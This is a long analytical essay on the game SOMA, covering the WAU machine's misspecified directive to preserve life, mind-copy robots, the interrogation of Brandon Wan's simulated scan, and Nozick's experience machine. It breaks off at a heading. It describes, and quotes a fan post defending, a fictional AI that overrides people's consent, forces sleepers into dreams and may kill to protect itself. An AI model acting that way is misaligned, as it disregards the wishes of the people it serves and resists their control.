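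### An instruction with the details missing

Whether the WAU succeeded with Sarah depends on what its task was. If it was supposed to preserve humanity, the death of the last human is the worst possible failure. If it was supposed to look after the people on the station, granting her request might be part of the job. A machine that protects a species has a reason to override individual members, and that reason gets stronger as fewer of them remain. Before the comet, the two goals would hardly ever have conflicted.

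The instruction also needed to specify what condition the people should be in. Quent, another commenter on Shamus's post, pointed out that the WAU's directive was to preserve life and didn't mention its quality. Decius thought the goal was so badly specified that the WAU regarded its tortured patients as successes. Felblood doubted this and suggested that the WAU might not understand that humans need to move about and be with one another. The game supports either reading, because the WAU would have left Amy where she was whether it didn't understand her needs or didn't care about them.

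Telling the WAU to give people a good life wouldn't have been enough. A machine might do that by injecting them with the right drugs, as Thomas Grip joked, while ignoring what they wanted. Requiring their agreement would have helped more. The WAU could have saved Amy in an emergency and then let her decide whether to go on living, and it would have had no grounds for keeping Sarah alive after she asked to die.

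A rule about consent also has to cover people who can't give it. Hospitals can ask relatives or look for instructions the patient wrote earlier. Some of Tau's crew had agreed to a brain scan for the ARK, but consent to being copied doesn't cover what should happen to the body. When Ross later asked whether "walking corpses would do", he was asking what the WAU should count as human. For Ivashkin and Auclair, someone also needed to decide in advance when the WAU should stop.

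## Carl Semken, Brandon Wan and the copies who believe they are people

The WAU also tries to save people by running scans of their minds in the station's robots. Unlike the two men in the beds at Tau, these copies can talk, and most of them tell Simon they are human. He tends to meet them when he needs the electricity they run on.

The first robot lies beside a control board at Upsilon, drawing power through two cables. Simon must pull out both to restart the site's power systems. The robot pleads with him to reconnect it, then dies. The SOMA Wiki identifies it as a copy of Vigdis Jonsdottir, Upsilon's dispatcher. Ambigaming Corner points out that it was happy and plainly wanted to stay plugged in, but at this stage Simon sees a clear line between humans and machines, and to him its words are only code. The player can't choose to leave one cable in, as they can with Amy.

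### Carl and the two levers

Further into Upsilon, a robot with one metal arm is stuck on a conveyor belt in the Assembly B hall. It has the voice of Amy's colleague Carl Semken. When Simon asks whether it is human, it sarcastically invites him to look at its arms and legs. According to *Why SOMA Matters*, it thinks it had an accident while steering a drone. Simon can't convince it otherwise, and it gets frustrated when he keeps trying.

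That belief fits the likely date of the scan. The *Timeline of events in SOMA* suggests that the WAU copied Semken during the pilot-seat session that made him sick in January 2103. If so, the last thing the robot remembers is steering a machine, and it has no memory of the fifteen weeks Semken lived afterward. His corpse is in a nearby corridor, and Simon can use the ID number on its badge to log in to the terminal that controls the power.

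Simon wants to radio for help from the communications centre upstairs, but the generator can't power it and everything else at once. Gamepressure's *Comm station*, a guide to this part of the game, says he has to cut the power to one of two other areas. The lever for Assembly B is at the far end of Carl's hall. Pulling it keeps the monster away but sends electricity surging through the robot, which wails in agony. The other lever is outside a room called Flow Control, next to a note warning people not to touch it. Pulling that one lets a hostile robot up the stairs, and Simon has to sneak past it to the terminal and then to the communications centre. According to the SOMA Wiki's walkthrough, a player who regrets pulling Carl's lever can pull it again and take the other route.

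Neither guide mentions what the Flow Control lever does to Carl. Urthdigger (2015), in the Steam post *Branching paths?*, reports that losing power there killed him, and that the other switch would have left him alive and in pain. An essay on the site Critical Video Game Studies also describes the choice as between agony and death. But in a Steam discussion with himmatsj (2015), a player called velkito remembers "killing Carl painfully" to avoid the monster, which would mean he dies on the safe route. Urthdigger's version seems more likely, because the essay supports it and the guides don't contradict it. If so, no lever leaves Carl as Simon found him, and players who face the monster for his sake risk themselves to give him a quicker death.

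The essay proposes a third option, which is to stop playing. Nobody hurts Carl then, but this only works for the player, because Simon would have to stay in Upsilon for good.

Thomas Grip told Game Developer that hearing a robot in pain raises the question of what consciousness is. "If I am sure that robots cannot possibly have a subjective conscious experience," he asked, why care whether they are hurt? Someone who is sure that Carl feels nothing has no more reason to spare him than to spare a metal can, but it is hard to stay sure while he screams. According to *Why SOMA Matters*, the screams convinced its author that Carl was human.

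### Goya, Bass and the cheerful helper

Javid Goya's copy, at Delta, has a better explanation for its body. It runs in a universal helper, one of the station's working robots, and believes it is Goya steering the robot from a pilot seat. Seeing its metal arms wouldn't correct the mistake, because a man steering a helper would see the same arms. The copy doesn't directly acknowledge Simon.

Game Developer describes Simon needing a part from a robot that wanders the ocean, talking happily to itself. The article doesn't name the robot, though Goya's fits the description. TV Tropes mentions a stun gun that burns out immediately after Simon uses it to disable a robot for its part. A player might reason that the helper is no different from a talking lawnmower. Destroying it would not be a mercy, because unlike Carl, it isn't suffering.

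Robin Bass's copy sits at the entrance to Theta and thinks it has reached the ARK. It is puzzled that nobody else is there, enjoys meeting Simon and worries when it considers that it might be somewhere else. Simon can't bring himself to tell it the truth. The player can leave it connected or remove its power, which makes it panic before it shuts down.

The living Bass believed in the ARK and told Catherine in July 2103 that "it's really important we do this". A game file quoted in *It's Always Heads* (Calixto, 2024) describes her as almost in tears before her scan and hoping to "end up on the other side". Catherine scanned her on 26 August, and Bass then killed herself in her bunk. The robot presumably remembers sitting down for the scan and then finding itself somewhere new, so its mistake is reasonable. This suggests that the WAU got hold of a scan made for the ARK. Kotaku's claim that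 the WAU stole such scans may be right about Bass, but it can't be right about Carl, whose original died before Catherine had scanned anyone.

Bass's robot is among the most contented of the WAU's patients, but only because it wrongly believes it is on the ARK. This could count as a success for a machine told to keep people happy, but not for one told to give people what they wanted, because Bass wanted to actually be on the ARK.

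### Knowing whether anyone is there

Grip's article on the PlayStation Blog starts with the problem of other minds. People know their own experiences directly but can't observe anyone else's. It seems possible for someone to behave exactly like a conscious person and feel nothing. In practice, people assume that others who look and act like them also feel as they do. Grip gave the example of this going wrong with some patients who seemed to be in comas but turned out to have been fully aware for years. His example is also a reason not to assume that the two silent men at Tau are unaware.

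The robots act like people without looking like them. In the *Transmissions* series, one machine has an almost perfect image of the face of Lissa Golaski, the daughter of one of the station's engineers, but it stutters and produces sentences that make no sense. Lissa was never on PATHOS-II, so the WAU seems to have had no scan of her and to have worked from a few voice recordings. Surely few people would say this machine has a stronger claim to a mind than Carl, even though it looks more human, which suggests that looks are not the best guide.

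A post on an Aarhus University website compares the game's monsters with its robots. The monsters keep some human features but don't seem human, while the robots have none and arouse unexpected sympathy. The post quotes Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, who saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

Carl screams because a copy of Semken's mind is responding to something happening to it, much as Semken would have. This makes his screams much harder to dismiss than those of an ordinary machine programmed to scream on cue, which would be evidence only of the programming. It doesn't prove that he feels pain.

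### Patients who can't see what is wrong

Grip's article offers anosognosia, a condition in which people are unaware of their own disability, as an explanation for how Carl could have a working human mind and not realize he is a robot. After a stroke, some patients who otherwise think normally can't move one arm but deny it. If a doctor asks them to move the arm, they say yes and act as if they have. When pressed, they may say that they don't feel like it, or that the arm isn't theirs.

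In *SOMA and Personal Identity*, a forum discussion, a poster with a degree in cognitive science describes a related condition called hemineglect. A patient asked to draw a clock puts all the numbers on the right-hand side and believes the drawing is complete. The poster thinks Soma extends real conditions like these into science fiction. A copied mind can't make sense of the circumstances "it's been squeezed into", so it ignores them or finds excuses.

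Carl denies that anything is wrong with his body, like a patient who claims to have moved a limp arm. Goya's copy offers a good excuse, and Simon likewise explains away his ability to breathe underwater, or a torch he didn't know he was carrying. According to TV Tropes, Catherine tells Simon that his scan edits his perceptions to reach a compromise between his situation and his expectations.

People with anosognosia are conscious, and nobody would think it harmless to hurt them because they were wrong about an arm. Carl's mistake about his legs is likewise no reason to ignore his screams. The comparison isn't exact, because a stroke damages the brain, whereas Carl's copy may be intact but attached to the wrong body.

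What Carl says and how he behaves both suggest that he is suffering, and there is usually little else to go on when judging whether someone is in pain. A sceptic could reply that a robot so wrong about its body might also be wrong about being in pain, but a claim about the body is easier to check, because a doctor can see whether an arm moves.

### Brandon Wan's interrogation

At Theta, Simon and Catherine need a security code to use the DUNBAT, the site's submarine. They get it from a brain scan of Brandon Wan, who worked with Theta's security officer and knew the code. The WAU plays no part in what they do to him.

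The Escapist's *Keep Continuity in SOMA to Finish the Theta Cipher Puzzle* lists the steps. After restarting the servers, Simon takes a working memory chip from a storeroom, selects Wan's name on the laboratory computer and uploads Wan's scan. Another chip holds the simulated places where Wan can wake up. The player chooses one and presses a button, and Catherine questions Wan. At first he panics and the simulation ends. Every run starts from the same scan, so Wan never remembers earlier runs.

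The setting matters because Wan expected to wake up in the room where Catherine scanned him. Jenelle Salisbury, then a philosophy graduate student, wrote about the scene in *SOMA and I* (2018), on the Blog of the APA. The people in the scans had understood that copies of them might exist somewhere, but they didn't seem to realise that they could wake up any number of times, each time feeling that their lives had continued directly. They "freaked out" when they were run in any setting other than the scan room.

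The simulated scan room isn't enough on its own, because Wan asks where Alice is, as a player explains in a Steam discussion with Grey Dragon (2015). Alice Koster was a colleague whom Catherine had scanned the day before him. Simon searches the living quarters, where Catherine unlocks Wan's room, and a recording there lets her hear Alice's voice. The player then adds Alice to the simulation, with Catherine speaking for her. Gamepressure's *Theta station* describes trying this on a beach and in a ski lodge before the scan room works. Wan thinks his scan has just finished and gives the code to someone he trusts.

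Catherine then tells him that he is only a simulation and shuts him down. The player can delete the stored scans afterwards or just switch off the computer.

Wan had agreed to be scanned for the ARK, not to be interrogated. The real Wan was last heard in January 2104, telling Alice and others that he would create a diversion so they could escape from Theta. Someone willing to do that might have freely given the code to anyone trying to save the ARK. But asking the copy honestly would have meant telling him he was a simulation, which might well have caused the same panic.

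### The case that they wronged him

Bostrom's description of mind crime in *Superintelligence* closely resembles this scene. He imagines a superintelligence that runs detailed simulations of people to study human psychology. It puts them in different environments and observes their reactions, then destroys them once they are no longer useful, as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. If the simulations are conscious, the machine has done terrible things to real beings without touching anyone outside the computer.

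The argument depends on the idea that what a mind is made of makes no moral difference. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defended this idea in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They argued that if two beings work in the same way and have the same experiences, both matter equally, even if one has a brain and the other runs on a chip. On this view, frightening Wan's copy is as bad as frightening Wan.

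Many players didn't feel they had done anything so serious. Shamus Young (2016), in *SOMA EP10*, thought the case was tricky but wasn't troubled by it while playing. He saw it as slightly upsetting someone for twenty seconds to survive, and Wan wouldn't remember it. He might have reacted differently to causing physical pain. He also thought Wan should have coped better, having grown up around the technology. Josh, a commenter on the post, doubted that anyone on the station had thought much about copying minds before the comet.

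Another commenter, Daemian Lucifer, objected that Catherine was killing a man at the end of each run and creating another for the next, rather than resetting one man's memory. Whether this is right depends partly on whether a copy is the same person as the original. Either way, Wan was frightened in every run that failed, and he suffered even if he didn't remember it, as does a patient who wakes during an operation and later forgets.

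Young's point about survival is stronger. Twenty seconds of fear seems a small harm if the code helps to save what remains of humanity. The code helped less than Simon and Catherine hoped, because the submarine escaped, but they couldn't have known that when they questioned Wan, so it can't count against them. Survival can't excuse Catherine's last remark to him, though, because she already had the code. TV Tropes lists the remark as a possible sign that she is a psychopath, but also suggests that she may just have been very stressed.

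The laboratory also makes much worse treatment easy. Wan can never prepare for a trick he has already seen through, as an ordinary prisoner could. One of Young's readers suggested running two copies of Wan together and telling them that whoever gave up the code would go on existing, and nothing about the equipment seems to rule this out.

### The case that a simulation feels nothing

If Wan's copy has no experiences, Simon and Catherine have only searched a file in an unusual way. An essay in the magazine 421 applies the best-known argument for the view that such copies have no experiences to the game. The American philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a manual. The replies make sense to people outside the room, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following rules for handling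 symbols isn't enough for a computer to understand anything.

Wan's copy reproduces the workings of a particular brain rather than following a manual of good answers. Searle considered a similar case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he replaced the manual with water pipes and valves arranged like the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. The person turns the valves and the right answers still come out, but Searle thought neither the person nor the pipes understood Chinese. He argued that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and that the pipes likewise copied the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce a mind.

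A simulated rainstorm contains no water, but Searle's critics think minds are more like calculations, which are still calculations when simulated. The rainstorm example doesn't show that they are wrong.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, one of the influences Grip named, made a stronger case for the copies in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that did the same job. The person would still behave normally and say that everything felt the same. If chips couldn't support experience, the person's experience would have to either vanish when a single cell was replaced or fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both unlikely and thought the experience would probably remain.

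Anosognosia shows that people can be badly wrong about themselves without noticing, but it does not seem to weaken this argument, because those patients have brain damage that explains the mistake. Chalmers's replacement chips do everything the old cells did, so there is no similar damage to explain one.

Neither argument settles whether Wan was conscious, but Catherine is in a poor position to rely on Searle's. According to TV Tropes, she treats the robots coldly, as machines that feel no pain or suffering, yet she is herself a scan running on a chip. If that showed that Wan felt nothing, it would show the same about her and Simon.

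The game tends to present the copies as people. Players see almost the whole story through the eyes of one, so they find it hard to believe that the copy isn't conscious.

### Acting without an answer

Philosophers have recently asked how people should treat a being when they can't tell whether it is conscious. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the American philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that a being deserves some consideration if there is a realistic chance that it matters. Doubt doesn't justify ignoring it, but people don't have to treat it as certainly conscious or put its interests above everyone else's.

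The opposite risk is that people will be too easily convinced. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the British philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that millions of users may see human-like consciousness in chatbots that are only imitating people. He also thinks AI might become conscious in a very unfamiliar way, and that current theories are too immature to determine whether it has. His warning about imitation applies well to Lissa's machine, which the WAU seems to have built from recordings. It applies less to Carl and Wan, because they are copies of human minds rather than systems that learned to sound human.

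Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that designers should make AI systems provoke emotions suited to their moral status. People shouldn't see a system that matters morally as a mere tool, or think that a mere tool is suffering. PATHOS-II fails this test badly. Carl and Wan are the same kind of being, but Carl screams through the hall while Wan disappears from a screen and comes back with no memory of it. A player could easily feel guilty about Carl and forget Wan.

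Sebo's approach clearly favors leaving Bass connected, because Simon loses nothing by doing so and even a small chance that she would suffer is a good reason not to unplug her. Carl's case is harder, because Simon can spare him pain only by facing a monster and, if Urthdigger is right, killing Carl. Simon and Catherine could have taken more care with Wan without giving up the code. They could have searched his room before waking him, started with the scan room and Alice, and let him go on believing that he was talking to her.

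## Terry Akers and the sleepers at Theta

The real Brandon Wan died on 16 January 2104 while holding off his former boss, Terry Akers. Akers had run Delta, where Wan and two others built satellite shells for him. His attack that day ended the refuge at Theta, where people from several sites had gathered. Some of them died, and others are still there when Simon arrives in May, breathing, joined to the WAU and apparently dreaming.

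According to the *Timeline of events in SOMA*, Theta's administrator told Akers in August 2103 that Delta's crew would move to Theta and that he would no longer be a leader. Akers refused rudely and stayed at Delta alone. Peter Strasky, Theta's dispatcher, offered him transport when the others arrived and again at Christmas.

During his five months alone, Akers began eating structure gel. It made his eyes sensitive to light, and he heard a voice telling him that he didn't need them to see, so he tore them out. On 13 January he won his thousandth game of chess against the computer. Two days later he told Strasky that he had changed his mind about coming to Theta.

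Strasky sent a team of divers who were working nearby. Akers attacked them and injected them with something, presumably gel. Shawn Evans, one of the divers, bled to death in Delta's control room, and Maggie Komorebi died trying to warn Theta. Akers then took their transport. Before leaving, he sent the WAU a message saying that he would "tuck them in" and "watch them sleep", as quoted on the SOMA Wiki.

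Theta's crew brought Akers inside unconscious and badly injured. Nadine Masters, the doctor, found that he had been living on gel for weeks and was malnourished. She stopped partway through typing her report. Her body still seems to be sitting at the computer, breathing, with the WAU's growths attached.

Akers attacked the rest of the crew alongside the Proxies, people whom structure gel has turned into monsters. *SOMA Enemies, Post-Release* (GhylTarvoke, 2015) describes the Proxies as blind and clumsy but able to hunt by sound. Akers hunts the same way, but he is faster and can move through the vents.

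Wan wrecked the lift and the controls for the stair door, trapping himself with Akers and some of the Proxies. According to TV Tropes, he made as much noise as he could to draw them away from the others, then locked himself in a room and cut his throat to avoid capture.

His diversion let five people escape towards Omicron. One of them, Vanessa Hart, blew up the spare oxygen to seal the tunnel behind them. But she was badly hurt and her suit leaked, so the others went on without her. They found Omicron locked and got no answer, because the black box overload had killed nearly everyone inside. They left Vigdis Jonsdottir, who had stopped responding, in stasis by the door. Strasky took off his helmet to avoid a slow death, and the others apparently ran out of air.

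Theta's staff list from 1 January, which names 21 people who were neither dead nor missing, helps to estimate how many the WAU might have kept. Excluding the two divers, the five who fled, and the three who died in the attack (Wan and two colleagues), 11 remain, including Masters. Some of them may also have died or become Proxies, so probably ten or fewer people on the list became sleepers.

### Whether the WAU sent Akers

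The SOMA Wiki's article on the WAU says the WAU told Akers he didn't need his eyes. The wiki's *Site Delta* article mentions only "a voice", which could have been a hallucination. Akers had been alone for months and was eating a substance that was changing his body.

Some evidence suggests that the WAU controlled Akers. GhylTarvoke lists "Puppet" and "Mindcoral Puppet" as other names for both Akers and the Proxies, which suggests that something else moves them. Mind coral is the growth that holds the sleepers. Jacob Halperin's second mouse experiment had shown that people could partly steer a body full of gel with an electric current, so the WAU might have been able to do the same.

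But Akers could still play chess and deceive Strasky. He also told the WAU his plans, which a puppet would have no reason to do. According to the wiki, the WAU doesn't appear to control Simon, Catherine or Ross, although it made or heavily altered all three. The most likely explanation is that the gel damaged Akers's mind, and perhaps gave him the idea of putting people to sleep, but that he planned much of the attack himself.

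If so, the WAU is less to blame for the divers' deaths. It is still responsible for what happened to the sleepers afterwards, because it kept them joined to itself for almost four months.

### Simon's dream

Akers catches Simon in the lower part of Theta. The player can't prevent this, according to Gamepressure's guide, and at first it looks as though Simon has died. He is then back in his Toronto apartment, talking to Ashley Hall, the friend who died in the car crash. According to the SOMA Wiki, she talks about the two of them being married. Simon soon wakes up inside a fleshy growth, and the player has to struggle out of it.

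Simon and Ashley were never a couple, though he had wanted them to be closer. TV Tropes suggests that the WAU found a woman he cared about in his memories and assumed she was his partner. The mistake seems to help him realise that he isn't really in Toronto.

Shamus (2016), in *SOMA EP12*, took the scene for an ordinary dream. He liked how the game hid Ashley's face and thought the marriage was the sort of unrealistic thing Simon might dream about. A commenter, Christopher, disagreed. He argued that the scene was a virtual world the WAU had made to save humanity and that the people in the growths were experiencing something similar, though he couldn't tell whether they shared one world or each had their own. Another commenter, NoneCallMeTim, was reminded of Catherine trying different settings on Wan's copy until he reacted naturally.

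Christopher's explanation fits the rest of the game better. Simon has the dream while in the same kind of growth as the sleepers, and the WAU had already built an artificial reality around Imogen Reed seven months before Theta fell. But Simon could also have dreamed that he had married a friend he loved without the WAU causing it.

Even if the WAU made Simon's dream, it is limited evidence about what the others experience. Simon is a scan running on a chip, while they have living brains. His dream is comfortable enough, but he escapes after what seems to the player like a minute or so, which doesn't show what four months would be like. The SOMA Wiki describes the people in the growths as comatose and unaware of what is happening to them, and TV Tropes describes the WAU's patients as withered bodies that can only "wheeze pitifully". Both descriptions are consistent with either a happy dream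 or a nightmare.

### Nozick's experience machine

Even if the dreams are pleasant, that may not be enough. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. While inside, they wouldn't know that none of it was real. In this first version, they choose two years of experiences at a time. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, they enter for life, and the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy".

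Nozick expected most people to refuse. He was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. If hedonism were true, people should plug in, because the machine would give them a more pleasant life. Their refusal suggests that they care about other things, including what they actually do and what sort of people they are. Someone in the machine might feel kind without having helped anyone. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide" (New Statesman, 2025).

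The fact that people prefer something doesn't by itself prove that it is valuable. Most people want wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't want it isn't making a mistake. The stronger version of Nozick's argument is that people care about reality because it matters to how well their lives go, and that this best explains their refusal. The experiments test whether there is another explanation.

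### Asking people who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, suspected that people were refusing to give up the lives they already had, whether or not those lives were real. He reversed the choice in a paper published in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and apologises. He explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, so your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug.

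De Brigard put the question to groups of 24 students. He told one group that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. He told another that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half still chose to stay. Among students who learned nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. He told a further group that reality was nothing like the life they knew, and nearly 60% chose to stay.

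If people valued reality as much as Nozick thought, far more of them would have left for Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

The groups were small, though, and the difference between 46% and 50% is one student. Many students chose to leave even when they didn't know what they would find. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that people who unplugged would lose their relationships, so those who stayed might have done so to keep their friends rather than because they preferred the status quo.

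Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato, argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) that status quo bias best explained why people usually refuse Nozick's machine. In a study published the following year, 84% of participants refused the original version. Weijers then changed the story in stages. Refusals fell by 16 percentage points when he removed details that might distract people, and by another 12 when he asked participants to choose for a stranger. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither choice was simply the status quo. Refusals fell by a further 12 points, leaving about 44% who thought he should choose reality.

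Some participants also ignored the rules of the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine worried, for example, that it might break down, although Nozick had said it worked perfectly. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of non-philosophers who made the same choice.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested Smith's point about relationships. In a survey of 140 Americans, 42% said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. Weijers told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. Of these, 68% said they should accept. Many people seem to value reality largely because their family and friends are in it.

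The first survey also suggested that people who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to plug in. Weijers tested many possible influences without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be a coincidence.

People may also dislike the idea of being attached to a machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 71% refused the machine, but roughly half were willing to take a pill that offered the same sort of experiences.

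### The case for leaving them asleep

The sleepers' situation is much worse than the ordinary life Nozick asked people to compare with the machine. The surface has burned, and nobody is left to rescue them. Their situation is closer to the prison in De Brigard's survey, or to the world in Weijers's survey in which everyone has already gone. Most people in both surveys preferred the machine.

The people who escaped from Theta were soon dead or in stasis, while Masters is still breathing in May. If she is having a good dream, it is hard to name a better alternative available to her. Unlike Amy Azzaro, she isn't conscious of being trapped. She may not have objected to a simulated life in principle, since eight of the 11 people who could be among the sleepers had let Catherine scan them for the ARK.

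But a person scanned for the ARK could get up and walk away. Nobody at Theta agreed to have their body joined to the WAU, and Wan killed himself to avoid it. He may not have known about the dreams, but he had seen how the Proxies took people. Every survey described here asked people to choose, so even a large majority in favour of the machine would not justify forcing someone into it.

Putting Theta's crew to sleep is the hardest of the WAU's actions to defend, and it can't be excused as an emergency measure, as its treatment of Amy could. The crew had little future, but most of them weren't dying when Akers arrived. A fan quoted by Kotaku Australia argues that the WAU had to stop people there from killing themselves, but the last suicide that the timeline links to a scan was on 2 September, more than four months earlier. Even a real danger of suicide wouldn't justify putting everyone to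 sleep permanently.

Waking the sleepers now could also be cruel, because they might be in terrible pain and would have nowhere to go. Someone could reasonably leave them alone for that reason and still think the WAU had wronged them. The machine could at least have tried asking them inside the dream, as De Brigard's visitor does.

### Adding happiness afterwards

Thomas Grip's joke about injecting people with the right drugs suggests how a machine might arrive at something like these dreams. When people turn out to need happiness as well as a pulse, the machine aims for a chemical state in the brain. The instruction now includes happiness, but the machine still has only a crude way to measure it.

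Nozick's machine would be a better replacement than the drugs because it supplies the experiences that usually make people happy, such as feeling that they have friends and have achieved something. If the programmers then required real friends, the WAU could connect the sleepers to one another (Christopher wondered whether it had), but they would still have no say in whether they stayed.

If the WAU created the dream, it tried to give Simon more than a pleasant feeling. It gave him his old apartment and a marriage to Ashley. It could have asked him and learned that they had never been a couple.

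## Simon as the WAU's best result, and the case for letting it continue

Simon could tear himself out of the growth at Theta because the WAU had given him a working body. He walks between the sites, repairs machines and argues with Catherine. Almost everyone else the WAU revived is trapped, unconscious, deluded or violent. Within days of the game's release, some players had decided that the WAU was finally getting its task right and that Simon should let it continue.

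### How the WAU made Simon-2

The mind was the scan David Munshi made in 2015, one of the first brain scans. According to the SOMA Wiki, it spread widely among doctors and students, who used it to learn and experiment. That probably explains how a copy reached a station founded about half a century later.

The body was Imogen Reed's, and she would have been unlikely to volunteer it. *SOMA and the ingredients of persuasion* (Lazoriss, 2015) says that Reed, as portrayed in the *Transmissions* series, insists that a scan won't be the real person. She resists Catherine's scanner so strongly that she has a seizure, and she distrusts the WAU when others call it a godsend. She died trying to kill the WAU, which then used her corpse.

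The WAU has no hands, so some machine must have put the cortex chip into her. Players on Frictional's forum noticed a dead robot by the pilot seat and a small trail of blood leading to it. One of them, BrokenJadeMirror, thought the robot had probably implanted the chip.

The *Timeline of events in SOMA* records at least one earlier attempt at the same seat. On 9 May 2103, exactly a year before Simon-2 woke, someone using an Upsilon account started a "WAU setup" there, but the computer found the program unreliable and denied the operation. The user was most likely the WAU, because the crew had left by then, apart from Carl Semken, who was dead, and Amy Azzaro, who was probably already trapped.

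### The players' case

On 25 September 2015, three days after the game came out, 1minus1is0 (2015), in *[MASSIVE PLOT SPOILER DISCUSSION]*, argued that the WAU was "the last best hope for humanity". The post was copied from Reddit and grew to nineteen points. Its author knew the game's logs well, and the timeline's compiler thanks the same user for helping with it.

In this account, the WAU puts minds into machines, learns from what goes wrong and tries again. The robots Simon meets are "sad and unfortunate failed experiments". The WAU keeps the scans, so destroying a robot doesn't permanently erase its mind. It shuts down a running copy only when it has no choice, because it regards each one as a separate human being. Simon-2 is the first with "a sound mind in a sound body". Given time, the WAU would make a body like his for everyone on PATHOS-II, and this "New Humanity" would repopulate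 the Earth and then the solar system.

The post explains the WAU's worst actions as rescues. The WAU put Theta's crew to sleep to stop them killing themselves, and it killed the people at Omicron because they were about to destroy it and every mind it had stored.

Thomas Grip hadn't expected anyone to see the game this way. He told Kotaku Australia that "tons of people" were siding with the WAU, and he acted out their argument that the ARK was a terrible project and that Simon had turned out well and was going to repopulate the Earth. Grip had never held that view himself, even after thinking about it, but he added, "But, shit, that argument is pretty good!" TV Tropes says he thinks both sides have a point, which makes a joking concession sound more considered than it was.

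### The RESTORE text

The post's most unusual evidence is a message on the pilot seat at Upsilon. The console beside the seat is optional reading, according to the SOMA Wiki's walkthrough, so many players probably missed it. Seven of the message's 36 words are "RESTORE". It begins "RESTORE LIFE SIMON JRT", goes on to include "RESTORE CONCEPT SOUL OK DEAD" and "RESTORE REED SAVE", and ends "RESTORE CARRY OK TURN POWER".

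1minus1is0 read this as a program running while the WAU built Simon. "RESTORE" is an instruction to change something, and "ME SENSE" checks the result. The WAU first tries to bring Simon to life and compares him with Munshi's old scan. It then tests whether he has a soul, and the result can be "OK" or "DEAD". The test fails, so the WAU tries again with Reed and with Simon's trauma, and this time it works. "CARRY" moves the result into the body, "TURN POWER" switches it on, and Simon wakes up.

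The player found this "heartbreakingly humane". The argument is that a machine can't try to restore a soul unless it has some definition of one, even a wrong one.

The message does connect the WAU's work at the seat with Simon, Reed and Munshi, but the rest of the translation is guesswork. The text sits inside a CDATA marker, which in XML, a common format for storing data, tells software to treat what follows as plain text. The marker doesn't define any words, though 1minus1is0 thought it might. Several of the words could be labels from Simon's medical file. "DAVID GRAPH LEGACY" would suit an old scan by David Munshi, and "TRAUMA" a patient with brain damage.

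"CONCEPT SOUL" is harder to explain as just a label, and Frictional presumably wanted players to wonder about it. But a program can have a variable called "soul" without its makers, or the program, knowing what a soul is. "RESTORE REED SAVE" is just as puzzling. If it means the WAU thought it was saving Reed, the WAU counted her as saved once a stranger's mind was moving her body.

### What the game supports

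The post mixes facts from the logs with predictions that nothing in the game confirms.

| Claim | Evidence in the game | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The WAU stores scans and can run them | The Vivarium held complete minds, and Simon's scan was 89 years old | Supported |
| It learns by trial and error | A refused attempt, many bad results, then Simon-2 | Possible |
| It never shuts down a copy | No known log shows it doing so | Possible |
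| It respects people's choices | It never asked Amy or the sleepers at Theta | Contradicted |
| It would give the living crew new bodies and repopulate the Earth | None | Invented |

The stored scans help the WAU's case less than they seem to. If every running copy is a separate person, as the post says, then a backup can't save a copy that dies, just as a fresh run of Brandon Wan's scan doesn't bring back the last one. The post's claim that the backups make the failures less serious therefore conflicts with its use of each copy's separateness to show how much the WAU cares.

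The plan to repopulate the Earth has some indirect support. In *How to Climb a Mountain*, one of the *SOMA Short Stories*, the Tau worker Antjie Coetzee climbs the outside of the space gun and reaches the surface a year after the comet. She finds sunlight and blue sea, but the toxic, ash-filled air kills her within the day. A body that didn't need clean air might last much longer. But the WAU has a limited number of scans and corpses, and nobody in the game suggests that its hybrids could have children. TV Tropes makes the same complaint about the ARK, where new people can only be made by designing them.

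Other players on the forum objected. Kein said the post read like fan fiction. RossisBoss couldn't see how anyone could look at Amy and still think it unreasonable to stop the WAU, and added that the machine was also harming the sea life. That last objection deserves more attention than it got, because with the surface dead, the ocean may hold most of the life left on Earth.

A more sympathetic player, humanoid, asked the hardest question. If the WAU killed to protect itself, why do notes at Omicron describe it doing all it could to reach Johan Ross's body and keep him alive, when he already wanted to destroy it? 1minus1is0 admitted that the notes "kinda" contradicted the claim of self-defence, and suggested that the deaths might have been an accident while the WAU was reviving Ross. 1minus1is0 added that "nobody knows what WAU is thinking" beyond its main directive. This is a sensible answer,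 but it weakens a post that had credited the WAU with understanding free will and with something very like love.

The post also describes the WAU as intelligent "beyond human comprehension". If so, it is hard to excuse what happened to Carl and Amy as a learner's mistakes, since a mind like that should have noticed that Carl was in agony. The SOMA Wiki's view that the WAU can't think makes the mistakes easier to forgive but leaves less reason to trust that the WAU will ever stop making them.

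### Learning or luck

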